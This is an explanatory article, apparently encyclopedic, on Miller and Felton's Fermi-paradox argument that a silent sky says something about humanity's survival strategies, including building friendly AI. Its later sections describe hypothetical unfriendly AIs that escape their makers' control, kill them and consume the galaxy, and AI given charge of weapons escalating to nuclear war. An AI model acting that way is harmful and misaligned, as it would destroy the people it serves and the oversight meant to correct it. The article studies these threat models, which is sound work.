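# Miller and Felton's argument from the Fermi paradox about failed attempts at friendly AI

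## The silent sky, the Great Filter and Bayes' rule

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood that other civilizations exist and the absence of any sign of them. In *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, Miller and Felton (2017) argue from this absence that humanity should put less trust in a plan to avoid extinction if earlier civilizations probably tried it, since none of them seems to have lasted and spread. They also argue that humanity should be slightly more willing to try building a superintelligent AI, because a failed attempt elsewhere might well have left traces across space, and astronomers have seen none.

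James D. Miller is a professor of economics at Smith College in Massachusetts. Smith College's *James Miller* page lists his specialties as law and economics, game theory and the economics of future technology. He and D. Felton published the article in the journal *Futures* in February 2017 (volume 86, pages 44 to 57). The account below relies on passages quoted from it in Turchin and Yampolskiy's *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* and Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

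### The Fermi paradox

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised it with colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1950. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) quote him as asking "Where are they?", though the people present later remembered slightly different versions.

The question has force because the universe is so large and so old. In *Where Are They?*, an essay for a general audience, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) counts on the order of 100 billion stars in our galaxy and 100 billion galaxies in the observable universe. Many of those stars have planets, and many of their planetary systems are far older than ours. If even a tiny share of them produced a technological species, some of those species had a head start of hundreds of millions of years or more.

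That is ample time to cross a galaxy. Bostrom considers self-replicating spacecraft, called von Neumann probes after the mathematician John von Neumann. Such a probe would land on a planet or asteroid, mine it for material, build copies of itself and send them onward. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so at a tenth of the speed of light the copies could reach every planet in it within a couple of million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, they would take perhaps twenty million years.

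The economist Robin Hanson doubts that reluctance among civilizations able to do this could explain much. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) points out that life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and that a few individuals are enough to open a new one even when the rest of the species has no interest. When imperial China closed itself to exploration, competing peoples in Europe explored instead. Bostrom likewise argues that a single expansionist civilization would fill the galaxy, whatever the others preferred.

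The colonists should also be easy to detect. Enough solar collectors orbiting a star would alter the light that reaches us from it, and Hanson thinks that more advanced colonists might take stars apart or enclose them in Dyson spheres, shells that capture a star's whole output, well within a million years of arriving. Yet astronomers have had great success in explaining planets, stars and galaxies by lifeless physical processes. The absence of any observed sign of civilizations beyond Earth is called the Great Silence. Bostrom cannot rule out that aliens are common and all keep out of sight, perhaps treating Earth as a kind of nature reserve, but he finds this implausible. Hanson observes that hiding would take remarkable coordination, since one dissenting group with a radio transmitter could reveal the others.

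### The Great Filter

Hanson's contribution was to treat the Great Silence as a measurement. He listed the steps by which dead matter might come to colonize the visible universe:

1. the right star system, including organic compounds
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
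8. the stage humanity has reached now
9. an explosion of colonization

The list is not meant to be complete, and the argument does not need it to be. A star system's chance of completing every step is the product of its chances at each step, given that it has passed the ones before. If each of the nine steps had a one-in-ten chance, one star in a billion would give rise to a colonizing civilization. Hanson puts the number of stars in our past universe at a billion trillion, so there would have been about a trillion such civilizations. We see none, so one or more of the steps must be far less likely than one in ten. The Great Filter is whatever makes them so unlikely.

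The improbability could lie in one step or be spread across many. Hanson counts roughly nine hard biological steps, plus the need for a suitable planet at the start and the need to avoid self-destruction at the end. If only one case in a hundred passed each of these eleven steps, one in 10²² would pass all of them, which is few enough to account for an empty sky.

Biologists cannot find the hard steps just by looking at how long each one took on Earth. Hanson explains why with a puzzle about locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The hour nearly always runs out. But in the rare cases of success, the third lock took 0.20 hours on average, and the fourth and fifth took 0.24 hours each, although the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. Anyone who got through must have been lucky at every hard lock, so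 the times don't show how hard each of those locks was. Humanity has likewise got through every step so far, and its history would look much the same whether a given step was hard or nearly impossible.

The Great Filter may lie mostly before humanity's present stage (an early filter) or mostly after it (a late filter). If the filter is early, hardly any other civilizations have reached this stage, and the silence is not a bad sign for humanity's future. If it is late, many civilizations have reached this stage and almost none went on to spread through space. Hanson points out that the easier the past steps were, the worse humanity's prospects are, because all the steps together must be hard enough to explain the silence.

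Bostrom offers several candidates for an early filter. Nobody has observed life arising from non-living matter, and experiments that imitate the early atmosphere have produced little beyond a few simple amino acids. Complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones and, as far as anyone knows, did so only once. Hanson also thinks most of the filter probably lies in biological evolution.

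A late filter would have to stop almost every civilization that reaches it. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord note that if only 99 percent of civilizations annihilated themselves, the paradox would largely remain, because the other one percent could still spread through space. Bostrom rules out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. He also rules out any collapse from which a species could recover, because a delay of a few thousand years is negligible compared with a head start of millions. He suggests instead a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always destroys them. There may be serious obstacles both behind and ahead of us, and a late filter may not exist at all.

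This reasoning led Bostrom to hope that Mars is dead. If life had arisen there independently of life on Earth, it would have started twice in one solar system and must have started millions of times across the galaxy. The origin of life could then no longer be the great obstacle, and more of the filter would have to lie in later steps, possibly ones still ahead of us. Traces of bacteria would rule out only the earliest steps as the main obstacle, but a vertebrate-like fossil would rule out nearly all the past ones. Bostrom writes that such a fossil would be "by far the worst news ever printed on a newspaper cover".

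The word "independently" matters here because, as Hanson notes, life that had travelled from one planet to the other would give us little evidence about how easily life begins. No one has yet established that Mars ever had life. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) reports organic molecules that could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and only samples brought back to Earth can settle which. *Mars Sample Return* (Anderson, November 2026) describes a new NASA effort to fetch the samples that the Perseverance rover has collected.

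### Bayes' rule

Life on Mars would show that life starts easily, but Bostrom explains why life on Earth does not. Intelligent life might arise on a good share of suitable planets, or on only one in a million billion. Under either hypothesis, everyone who asks how common it is will find that their own planet produced it. As long as the universe is large enough to contain a few successes, we should expect this observation under both hypotheses, so it favours neither. Bostrom advises asking what each hypothesis predicts we should observe.

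Bayes' rule turns that advice into arithmetic. For two rival hypotheses A and B and an observation E, it reads:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = (P(A) / P(B)) × (P(E | A) / P(E | B))

P(A | E) means the probability of A given that E has occurred. The left-hand side is the odds of A against B after the observation. On the right, the first fraction is the odds before the observation, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the observation is under A as under B. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, as in the case of life on Earth. A large ratio moves them a long way towards A, and a ratio below 1 moves them towards B.

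*New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020) likens humanity to a person who is about to climb a mountain and believes that everyone who tried before died in the attempt. The summit corresponds to colonizing the galaxy. The text is a blog post that summarizes one of Miller's lectures, and Miller checked it before publication. The worked example below uses Miller's comparison, but its numbers are invented for illustration.

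Suppose the mountain is either manageable and kills one climber in ten, or deadly and kills nine in ten. From its appearance, the climber puts the odds at 9 to 1 that it is manageable. He then learns that one person has tried it and died. A death is nine times as probable on a deadly mountain as on a manageable one, so the likelihood ratio is 9 in favour of "deadly", and the odds that the mountain is deadly rise from 1 to 9 to even. A second death raises them to 9 to 1, and a third to 81 to 1, a probability of almost 99 percent. Although the mountain has not changed, the climber's estimate of his own chance of dying has risen from 18 percent to 89 percent.

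Multiplying once for each death assumes that the deaths are independent of one another, given the kind of mountain. If the three had been roped together and fallen in one accident, their deaths would count for little more than a single death, and the climber would be back near even odds. The size of the ratio matters just as much. News that is only 1.1 times as probable on a deadly mountain as on a manageable one moves even odds to 11 to 10, or from 50 percent to about 52.

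### Strategies, friendly and unfriendly

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. An existential risk strategy is a civilization's plan for avoiding extinction or permanent collapse. Hanson mentions two modest examples: special caution about physics experiments that might destroy the world, and sealed habitats, similar to Biosphere 2 in Arizona, in which some people might survive a disaster. Turchin and Yampolskiy add worldwide systems of control and a store of data about humanity on the Moon.

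Building an AI can be such a strategy too. A superintelligent AI, one smarter than any person, might be able to protect its makers against other dangers, and Turchin and Yampolskiy raise the possibility that only an AI could manage risks such as those from synthetic biology. Whether it would do so depends on its goals. A superintelligent AI is friendly if its goals are good for its makers and unfriendly if they are not. The online essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") uses the terms in much the same way.

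An AI can be "unfriendly" without malice. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. People and their planet consist of matter that could be made into paperclips, and so does everything else within reach. Once the AI had used up its home world, it would have reason to go on to other stars. Miller and Felton describe it as a thing that "expands into the universe, destroying everything in its path". They are concerned with how a civilization that sets out to build a friendly AI might lose control of it and create such a machine by accident.

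## What the failure of earlier civilizations would say about our plans

If a late filter stopped every civilization before us, some of them presumably saw the danger and tried to avoid it. Miller and Felton draw a conclusion about the plans they would have chosen, in a passage that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Other civilizations reached humanity's present stage before us.
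2. They reasoned much as we do, so they thought of many of the same existential risk strategies.
3. They tried the most attractive strategies first, meaning those with the "lowest cost, fewest negative side effects, and highest chance of success".
4. None of them survived and spread visibly through space.
5. The most attractive strategies have therefore probably failed already, and we should trust them less than we otherwise would.

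Miller and Felton call these strategies "low hanging fruit". Refuges are an example. In his blog post *Very Bad News*, Hanson became more worried about a late filter and "far more eager to improve our refuges". But refuges cost far less than travel to other stars, and any species that worries about disasters is likely to think of them. If they were enough to get a civilization past the filter, some earlier civilization should have survived its disaster in one and gone on to colonize the galaxy. So the possibility of a late filter, which made Hanson want better refuges, is also a reason to doubt that refuges would be enough.

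The argument assumes that other civilizations reasoned as we do, but they may not have. Species with different bodies and politics might have made different plans, and we could then learn less about our own plans from their failures. But a late filter has to stop almost every civilization, so if one exists, almost all of them failed despite their differences.

### Three civilizations and one strategy

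How much trust a strategy should lose depends on how likely it is that others tried it. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a strategy works either for every civilization that tries it or for none, and that we start by thinking these equally likely. Three earlier civilizations each had an independent, even chance of trying it. We would see any success, but we would see nothing from a civilization that failed or never tried the strategy.

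If the strategy works, the sky is silent only if all three civilizations passed it up, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8. If it doesn't work, silence is certain. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(works | silence) = (1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

Our belief that the strategy works falls from 0.50 to 0.11.

Our confidence in a less obvious strategy falls much less. If each civilization had only a one-in-ten chance of trying it, there is a 73 percent chance of silence even if the strategy works, so our confidence in it falls from 50 to 42 percent. This can change which strategy we should prefer. An obvious strategy that looked 80 percent likely to work, and that each civilization had an even chance of trying, drops to 33 percent, below the less obvious one.

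The result also depends on the simplifying assumptions. If a good strategy saves only half of the civilizations that try it, silence is weaker evidence against the strategy, and the probability that it is good falls from 0.50 to 0.30 instead of 0.11. If the three civilizations think so much alike that either all of them try the strategy or none do, they count as one trial. Silence then has a probability of 1/2 if the strategy works, and the probability that the strategy is good falls only to 0.33. The example also assumes that we could not see a failure, so a strategy whose failure would be visible needs a different calculation.

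### New knowledge, wrecked planets and speed

Miller and Felton advise astronomers to look for knowledge that earlier civilizations could not have had. Their example is dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. Perhaps a civilization like ours could not have detected it a billion years ago, because the universe had not yet expanded enough. If so, they argue, we should put extra resources into using that knowledge to escape the filter.

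The date in this example is probably wrong. According to *The Return of a Static Universe and the End of Cosmology* (2007), observers could not have noticed dark energy when the universe was a tenth of its present age, but that was more than 12 billion years ago. A billion years ago the universe was more than nine-tenths of its present age, and astronomers could probably have found dark energy much as ours did. Miller and Felton offer the example only as a supposition, and their principle doesn't depend on it. The example does show how hard their advice is to follow, since any earlier species with laboratories could have studied most of physics, chemistry and biology.

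Miller and Felton also want astronomers to look for planets destroyed by physics experiments "gone horribly wrong", because finding one could help us learn what to avoid. Turchin and Yampolskiy fear that we could otherwise learn what killed other civilizations only by exploring space extensively, and that our own most dangerous period would probably be over by then.

Many dead civilizations would be hard to detect, however. *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* (Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James, 2015) uses Earth as a model to work out what telescopes might see of a civilization that had killed itself. If all the world's nuclear weapons exploded at once, the flash would look as bright as a nearby gamma-ray burst only from within about eight times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To be detectable from another star system, the explosion would have to be at least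 a billion times more powerful. Fallout would make the air glow green, but only for several years. Dust would darken the atmosphere for longer, but an asteroid impact could do the same. If an engineered disease killed every animal on a planet, the decaying bodies would release telltale gases for about thirty years. Some other traces last far longer, but to catch the short-lived ones, a telescope would have to be pointing at the right planet in the right few years out of billions. Finding none would therefore be weak evidence about how many civilizations died in these ways.

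Turchin and Yampolskiy report that Miller and Felton also advise getting past the filter as quickly as possible. Miller describes the present as a period when humanity can already destroy itself but cannot yet settle other stars, and moving faster would shorten that period. Once self-replicating probes were on their way, a disaster on Earth could no longer end the expansion. A successful launch would also be evidence that we had passed the filter, because earlier civilizations apparently never got that far.

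But developing powerful technologies faster leaves less time to make them safe. Hurrying into space is also an obvious idea, so we should trust it less, for the same reason we should trust other obvious ideas less. According to Turchin and Yampolskiy, Miller and Felton themselves noted that the better prepared a civilization is to colonize space, the more likely it is to fall into the trap.

Turchin and Yampolskiy also mention Hanson's proposal for automatic radio transmitters that would start only after a catastrophe. These would warn other civilizations even if they did nothing for us. But nobody on Earth has picked up such a warning. If the transmitters are as cheap as they seem, either there were very few civilizations or very few of them thought of the idea.

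### Death in Damascus

Earlier civilizations could also have followed Miller and Felton's advice. They may have seen no sign of other civilizations, concluded that the obvious strategies had failed, and turned to less obvious ones. If they did, those strategies failed too.

Carl Shulman made this objection in *Future Filter Fatalism*, a 2012 blog post that predates Miller and Felton's article. It begins with a story that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says that he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo that night, and Death comes for him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew they were to meet in Aleppo.

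Shulman argues that if a large part of the filter lies ahead, civilizations almost never adopt a strategy that works. The mere fact that we adopted a strategy would then be strong evidence that it will fail, just as the man's choice of a hiding place is evidence that Death will be there. To expect success, we would have to think the strategy very good and be very confident that hardly anyone else had adopted one as good. Knowing about the Great Filter would not make us unusual enough, because other civilizations could know about it too. Shulman allows an exception for a strategy that only "some bizarre fluke" made possible.

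Suppose the three civilizations were each equally likely to choose either of two strategies, one obvious and one less so. Each strategy has an even chance of working, independently of the other. If both work, silence is impossible. If only one works, the probability of silence is 1/8, and if neither works, silence is certain. Given silence, the probability that each strategy works falls from 0.50 to 0.10, so we gain nothing by avoiding the obvious one.

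But if only a quarter of civilizations made the correction, each had a three-in-four chance of choosing the obvious strategy. Belief in that strategy then falls to 0.01, while belief in the other falls only to 0.29. So Miller and Felton's advice is still useful if most civilizations didn't follow it, but it loses its value as following it becomes more common.

Shulman's argument is a reason for pessimism about every strategy, but it doesn't follow that we should do nothing. Shulman grants that a strategy might improve our chances even if we remained almost certain to fail. Raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to two in a thousand would still be worth a great deal.

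### Choosing at random

Turchin and Yampolskiy accept the comparison with Death in Damascus and look for a way to cheat Death. They take their method from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), which discusses a version of the story in which Death predicts the traveller's choice perfectly. In a variant by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, the traveller can pay a dollar for a truly random coin. Death can foresee whether he will buy it but not how it will land. If he uses the coin to choose the city, he has a 50 percent chance of living, compared with no chance if he chooses for himself.

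Some decision theories don't recommend buying the coin. A traveller who considers only what his act could cause may reason that Death is already in one of the cities and a coin can't move him, so the dollar is wasted. Soares and Levinstein reply that Death predicts the traveller's choice by going through the traveller's own reasoning, so Death will expect whatever choice that reasoning leads to. Something similar may hold between civilizations. Our choice cannot cause the choices of earlier civilizations, but if ordinary reasoning leads us to a strategy, it probably led them to it too. Turchin and Yampolskiy say that for the filter, our being typical takes the place of Death's foresight.

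Miller and Felton propose that humanity make some of its largest decisions once, with a quantum random number generator. Its output might determine which one of nanotechnology, high-energy physics experiments and synthetic biology to give up, how fast the world should develop, or even whether it should be democratic or totalitarian. They regard this as a last resort, a "plan D".

Turchin and Yampolskiy calculate that choosing at random has only a small chance of success. If 100 civilizations reached our stage and random choice saved one in ten, about ten should have survived, and we would see them. We see none, which suggests that the chance is no better than about one in 100. They get a similar figure from seven random yes-or-no decisions, which have 2⁷ = 128 possible outcomes. If only one outcome is safe, the chance of hitting it is a little under 1 percent. They consider this better than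 the zero chance of a civilization that makes the same mistake as everyone else.

This limit applies only if the earlier civilizations chose at random. If 100 of them had each taken a gamble with a one-in-ten chance of survival, the probability that none survived would be about one in 38,000. With a one-in-100 chance, it would be 37 percent, so silence would not be surprising. If nobody had tried the gamble, we could learn nothing about its odds from the silence. In the story, the city without Death is always safe, but none of the 128 outcomes may be safe.

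If every earlier civilization gave up its best plan for a random one, bad random choices might have destroyed nearly all of them. In a draft that Turchin posted online for comment, Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore suggest a "meta-random" strategy, in which a civilization first tosses a coin to decide whether to make its decisions at random or follow the plan that looks best. They argue that about half of all civilizations would then never randomize, so randomizing could not be what destroyed all of them. However, if the best-looking plan is fatal, the first toss halves the chance of survival, from one in 128 to one in 256.

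Tossing a coin may also add little to the randomness that already exists. The blog post *Dicing with death* points out that the value of Ahmed's coin depends on what else Death can foresee. If Death can't predict how an undecided traveller will choose, indecision gives the same 50 percent chance without a coin. Civilizations already differ through many accidents of biology and history. A filter that stopped all of them despite those accidents might well stop a civilization that tossed coins too.

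The plan also requires the whole world to obey the result, since otherwise different groups would do different things. Hanson argues in *Two Types of Future Filters* that a powerful world government could be a late filter if it feared losing control of distant colonists and prevented expansion for as long as life lasted. An authority strong enough to enforce a random choice might also be strong enough to prevent expansion.

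### The second student

Vladimir Slepnev, who commented on the draft, doubted that randomness was the whole answer. He imagined an exam whose only question is to guess which fruit the examiner is thinking of. You are the second student to take it, and you know that the first was as smart as you and failed. The first student probably said "apple", so you should say something else. If N students failed before you, you should avoid the N most likely answers. Miller and Felton's advice follows the same reasoning, which beats choosing at random because it avoids answers that have probably failed.

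For civilizations, it would mean trying the next strategy on a list ordered from most to least promising. Turchin and Yampolskiy put its chance of success below 1/(N + 1), because it initially looked no better than any of the N strategies above it. That figure ignores the evidence from the failures. If the fruit can only be an apple or an orange, "orange" is certain to be right once "apple" has failed, even if it was less likely at first. Unlike the exam question, though, a late filter may have no solution.

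Turchin replied in the comments that civilizations, unlike students, don't know their place in the queue. If every civilization guesses that about 100 came before it, all of them will skip the same 100 strategies, choose the same next one and fail together. Slepnev at first insisted that randomizing could not help, because for any belief about N, one answer must have the best chance. He then accepted that it could help a student who is equally likely to be first or second and knows only that, if he is second, the first student failed.

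A small calculation shows why he was right to randomize. Suppose that the fruit is an apple with a probability of 60 percent and an orange with 40 percent, and that the second student takes the exam only if the first fails. If they know their places, one can say "apple" and the other "orange", so one of them always passes. If they don't, and both say "apple", the chance that either passes is 60 percent. If each says "apple" with a probability of 60 percent and "orange" otherwise, that chance rises to 76 percent. The first student's own chance falls from 60 to 52 percent, while the second's chance, if that student takes the exam, rises from zero to 50 percent. A civilization that randomizes therefore lowers its own chance of success if it is in fact the first.

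Research on search problems also finds that randomness can replace much of the missing coordination. In *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, Korman and Rodeh (2017) studied searchers who look for a treasure in a set of boxes and cannot coordinate. If every box is equally likely to hold the treasure, each searcher can open boxes at random, skipping those it has already tried, and the search takes about twice as long as a fully coordinated one. *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) has a similar result for players who each choose one site and get no second try. If they all use the best shared random strategy, their coverage of the valuable sites is within a small constant factor of what a central plan would achieve. But these results measure the success of the group. Most civilizations that chose at random in this way would still die, and only the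 few that happened to choose well would benefit.

Turchin suggested that civilizations could do better by choosing a strategy according to the age of the universe than by choosing at random. Every civilization can estimate that age, so early ones could take the first strategy on a ranked list and later ones could move further down. Like Miller and Felton's search for new knowledge, this relies on a difference in date rather than on being cleverer than everyone else. But it would work only if civilizations that never communicate ranked their strategies in much the same order and had a fair idea of how often new civilizations arise.

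If there is no late filter, the obvious strategy may be the best one, and all these ways of avoiding it would then lower our chance of success. *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, an online essay, recommends choosing a single policy for both kinds of universe, since we don't know which kind we live in. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the best-looking plan has an 80 percent chance of success if there is no late filter and no chance if there is one. A random plan has a 40 percent chance without a late filter and a 1 percent chance with one. The random plan is then better only if we are more than about 97.6 percent sure that a late filter exists. Turchin and Yampolskiy agree that the decision should depend on how likely a late filter is, and they suggest looking for evidence in the search for life on Mars and for Earth-like planets with oxygen-rich air.

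## Why the absence of runaway AIs counts as evidence

A failed attempt to build a friendly AI could produce a paperclip maximizer that goes on to consume other stars, which a distant astronomer could see, whereas a failed refuge would leave nothing visible. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, Miller and Felton argue that the absence of such disasters is evidence that civilizations have not repeatedly tried this strategy and failed. They conclude, as quoted by Turchin and Yampolskiy, that the Fermi paradox should make us "at least slightly more willing" to attempt a self-improving superintelligent AI, "precisely because such an attempt might go horribly wrong".

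The danger of a runaway AI counts in the plan's favour only because it would make failures visible. If many civilizations had tried the plan and failed, we should be able to see the results.

### Why an unfriendly AI should be visible

Katja Grace put this idea forward before Miller and Felton, in a 2010 blog post titled *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*. A companion post, *SIA says AI is no big threat*, explains the reasoning. Suppose an AI built on Earth would go on to reshape the reachable universe. If an earlier civilization in our past light cone (the region of space and time from which light could have reached us by now) had been in the same position, its AI would already have reshaped our surroundings. Apparently none has. So if such an AI lies in our future, the whole Great Filter must lie in our past.

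Hanson credited Grace with the point in *Beware Future Filters*, a 2010 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Looking for dangers that could make up a late filter, he ruled out a powerful unfriendly AI because "we'd see the paperclips out there". He ruled out grey goo, a mass of self-copying nanomachines, for the same reason, unless it spread slowly. His remaining candidates included engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden extreme climate change and a totalitarian government that ends growth.

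Gregory Lewis, writing as Thrasymachus, expanded a similar remark by Hanson into the 2012 essay *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. Lewis pointed out that belief in a late filter is in tension with fear of unfriendly AI. If the filter is late, many civilizations have reached our stage, and the absence of visible expanding AIs suggests that such AIs are not what usually destroys them. If unfriendly AI is the main danger at our stage, few civilizations can have got this far, so the filter must be mostly early. Miller pursued this tension in a 2019 article.

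None of this shows that AI is safe. As Lewis notes, intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one-in-ten chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligent AI. In that case, we would see no sign of aliens or their AIs, even though our own AI would probably kill us.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy cites Miller and Felton as suggesting that alien superintelligences could explain the Fermi paradox, and adds that an "uncontrollable but inevitable" superintelligence could do so. But in the passage he quotes, Miller and Felton treat the silence as evidence that attempts at friendly AI have not repeatedly failed, whereas his explanation requires AI to have escaped control almost everywhere. His explanation also conflicts with his paper with Turchin, which argues that unfriendly AI cannot be the filter because it could still launch von Neumann probes. It could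 work if runaway AIs killed their makers and then shut themselves down, a possibility that Turchin and Yampolskiy mention only in passing.

### Three civilizations and a visible failure

The earlier example of three civilizations shows how much difference visibility makes. Keep its assumptions, but suppose that we would see a failure as well as a success. The sky is then silent only if nobody tried, which has a probability of 1/8 whether or not the strategy works:

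P(works | silence) = (1/2 × 1/8) / (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/8) = 1/2

Our belief that the strategy works stays at 0.50. When failures were silent, it fell to 0.11.

Our confidence that the strategy works stays at 0.50 when we see neither runaway AIs nor civilizations that a friendly AI has saved. The absence of runaway AIs alone would raise it to 0.89, because we would certainly see none if the strategy works, but would have only a 1/8 chance of seeing none if it doesn't. The absence of saved civilizations lowers it by exactly as much. We can infer from the silence that few civilizations, or none, tried to build a friendly AI, but not how often such attempts fail.

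Friendly AI therefore gains only relative to strategies whose failures we would not see. Suppose we initially think refuges are 60 percent likely to work and friendly AI 20 percent, and that each civilization had an even chance of trying either one. The silence would lower our estimate for refuges to 16 percent and leave friendly AI at 20, so we would now narrowly prefer friendly AI.

### Why nobody may have tried

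Miller and Felton themselves raise the counterargument that earlier civilizations may have chosen not to try to build a friendly AI because they had "uncovered evidence that building one was too difficult or too dangerous", in which case the absence of attempts would be a warning.

Suppose, again for illustration, that we start with even odds on whether friendly AI is too dangerous to try. If it is, most civilizations find out in time and only one in 20 tries it. If it isn't, half do. The chance that none of the three tried is 0.95³, or 0.86, if it is too dangerous, and 1/8 if it is not. The silence then raises the probability that it is too dangerous from 0.50 to 0.87, leaving only 0.13 that it is safe enough. Friendly AI has then lost nearly all its advantage over a strategy that fails silently.

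This result depends on how well civilizations can judge the danger beforehand, because their restraint should worry us more if they were good at recognizing it. If one in four would try to build friendly AI even when it is too dangerous, the probability rises to 0.77 instead of 0.87. If they can't judge the danger at all, they try equally often in both cases and the odds stay even.

If there were many civilizations, the restraint would also have to be nearly universal. If 100 had existed and each had a one-in-20 chance of trying to build a superintelligent AI, the chance that none tried would be about 0.6 percent. Restraint also doesn't explain why the cautious civilizations are missing. They could have spread through space without a superintelligent AI, so something else must have stopped them, unless there were very few of them.

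Civilizations may also have died out before they could try to build AI. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested that 99.9 percent of them might destroy themselves in the century or so between inventing nuclear weapons and inventing human-level AI. In that case, we could learn nothing about how dangerous AI is from the absence of attempts, and the main threat would be something that comes sooner.

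### Failures that leave no trace

Miller and Felton say only that a failed friendly AI "might have left a trace". Suppose half of all failed AIs leave none. If the strategy doesn't work, each civilization has a 1/2 chance of not trying it and a 1/4 chance of trying and failing without a trace. The chance of a silent sky is then (3/4)³, or 0.42, compared with 1/8 if the strategy works. A silent sky therefore lowers the probability we assign to the strategy working from 0.50 to 0.23. The table gives the result for other shares of failed AIs that leave no trace.

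| Failed AIs that leave no trace | Chance of silence if the strategy doesn't work | Belief that it works, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| One in ten | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Half | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Nine in ten | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.11 |

Even a modest share of silent failures is enough to pull friendly AI down towards the other strategies.

An AI with a limited goal might leave no trace. In the comments on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, one reader imagined an AI instructed to make everyone on Earth as happy as possible for as long as the Sun lasts. It might stimulate the pleasure centres of everyone's brain, find a way to blow up the Sun, and then shut down because its task was complete. Another reader replied that an AI trying to maximize its chance of success would send out probes to check that nothing had gone wrong, such as aliens restoring the Sun. An AI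 could use more matter and energy for almost any goal, so its designers would have to penalize it for taking them.

People trying to build a friendly AI are most likely to add such a penalty. If they got the rest of its goals wrong, the AI could kill them without spreading into space. Failed attempts at friendly AI may therefore be harder to detect than AIs whose builders took no precautions. This weakens Miller and Felton's argument in the case they care about.

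The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio doubt more generally that machines would spread. In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, published in *Scientific American*, they suggest that biological intelligence may be only a brief phase before machines take over. Natural selection favoured creatures that competed and multiplied, but Rees and Livio do not expect it to shape the machines. The online essay *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* quotes their conclusion that later evolution "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all".

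That may be true of many machines, but it would have to be true of almost all of them. If even a few made copies of themselves that varied slightly, natural selection would again favor the versions that copied themselves most, and these would soon outnumber the rest. The essay *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* adds that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expanding.

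### AIs that die with their makers

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett argues that AI may be the Great Filter. He proposes that civilizations typically last only 100 to 200 years after they begin communicating by radio, because AI develops much faster than the ability to settle other planets. Rival groups might put AI in charge of weapons, and its rapid decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Or a superintelligent AI might kill its makers, for example with an engineered virus.

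A nuclear war would leave little for us to see, but it would be a failure of military AI, not of an attempt to build friendly AI. The virus would leave the AI running. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy, but he doesn't explain why none has. The blog Centauri Dreams makes the same objection in *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024), arguing that our searches for alien technology should find the machines that outlived their makers.

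On optimistic assumptions, Garrett estimates that about one communicating civilization arises in our galaxy per century. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, and radio searches could easily miss them. But at that rate, 50 million would have arisen over the past five billion years. A single AI that outlived its makers and kept spreading could have filled the galaxy, so the short lifetimes of civilizations don't explain why we see no machines.

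Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, gives a reason why the machines might stop. He expects falling birth rates to end civilizations, with machines doing more of the work as populations shrink. He thinks the machines will never become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working once their makers are gone. But bacteria spread even though, as far as anyone knows, they aren't conscious, and a machine with instructions to copy itself could also spread without being conscious.

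The death of an AI along with its makers can help explain the Fermi paradox only if the AI dies before it sends out self-replicating probes. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter that strikes after a civilization has developed such probes is irrelevant to the paradox.

### Quiet expansion

Launching probes might take little energy by the standards of a spacefaring civilization. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a civilization whose AI systems can run and extend industry beyond its home planet with little biological help. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at one percent of the speed of light has about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space, as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun, could gather in several hours. By launching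 one probe a year for 10,000 years, the civilization could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems Ivliev counts within 100 light years. If each probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

Ivliev expresses the case for sending them as a simple condition:

pV > c

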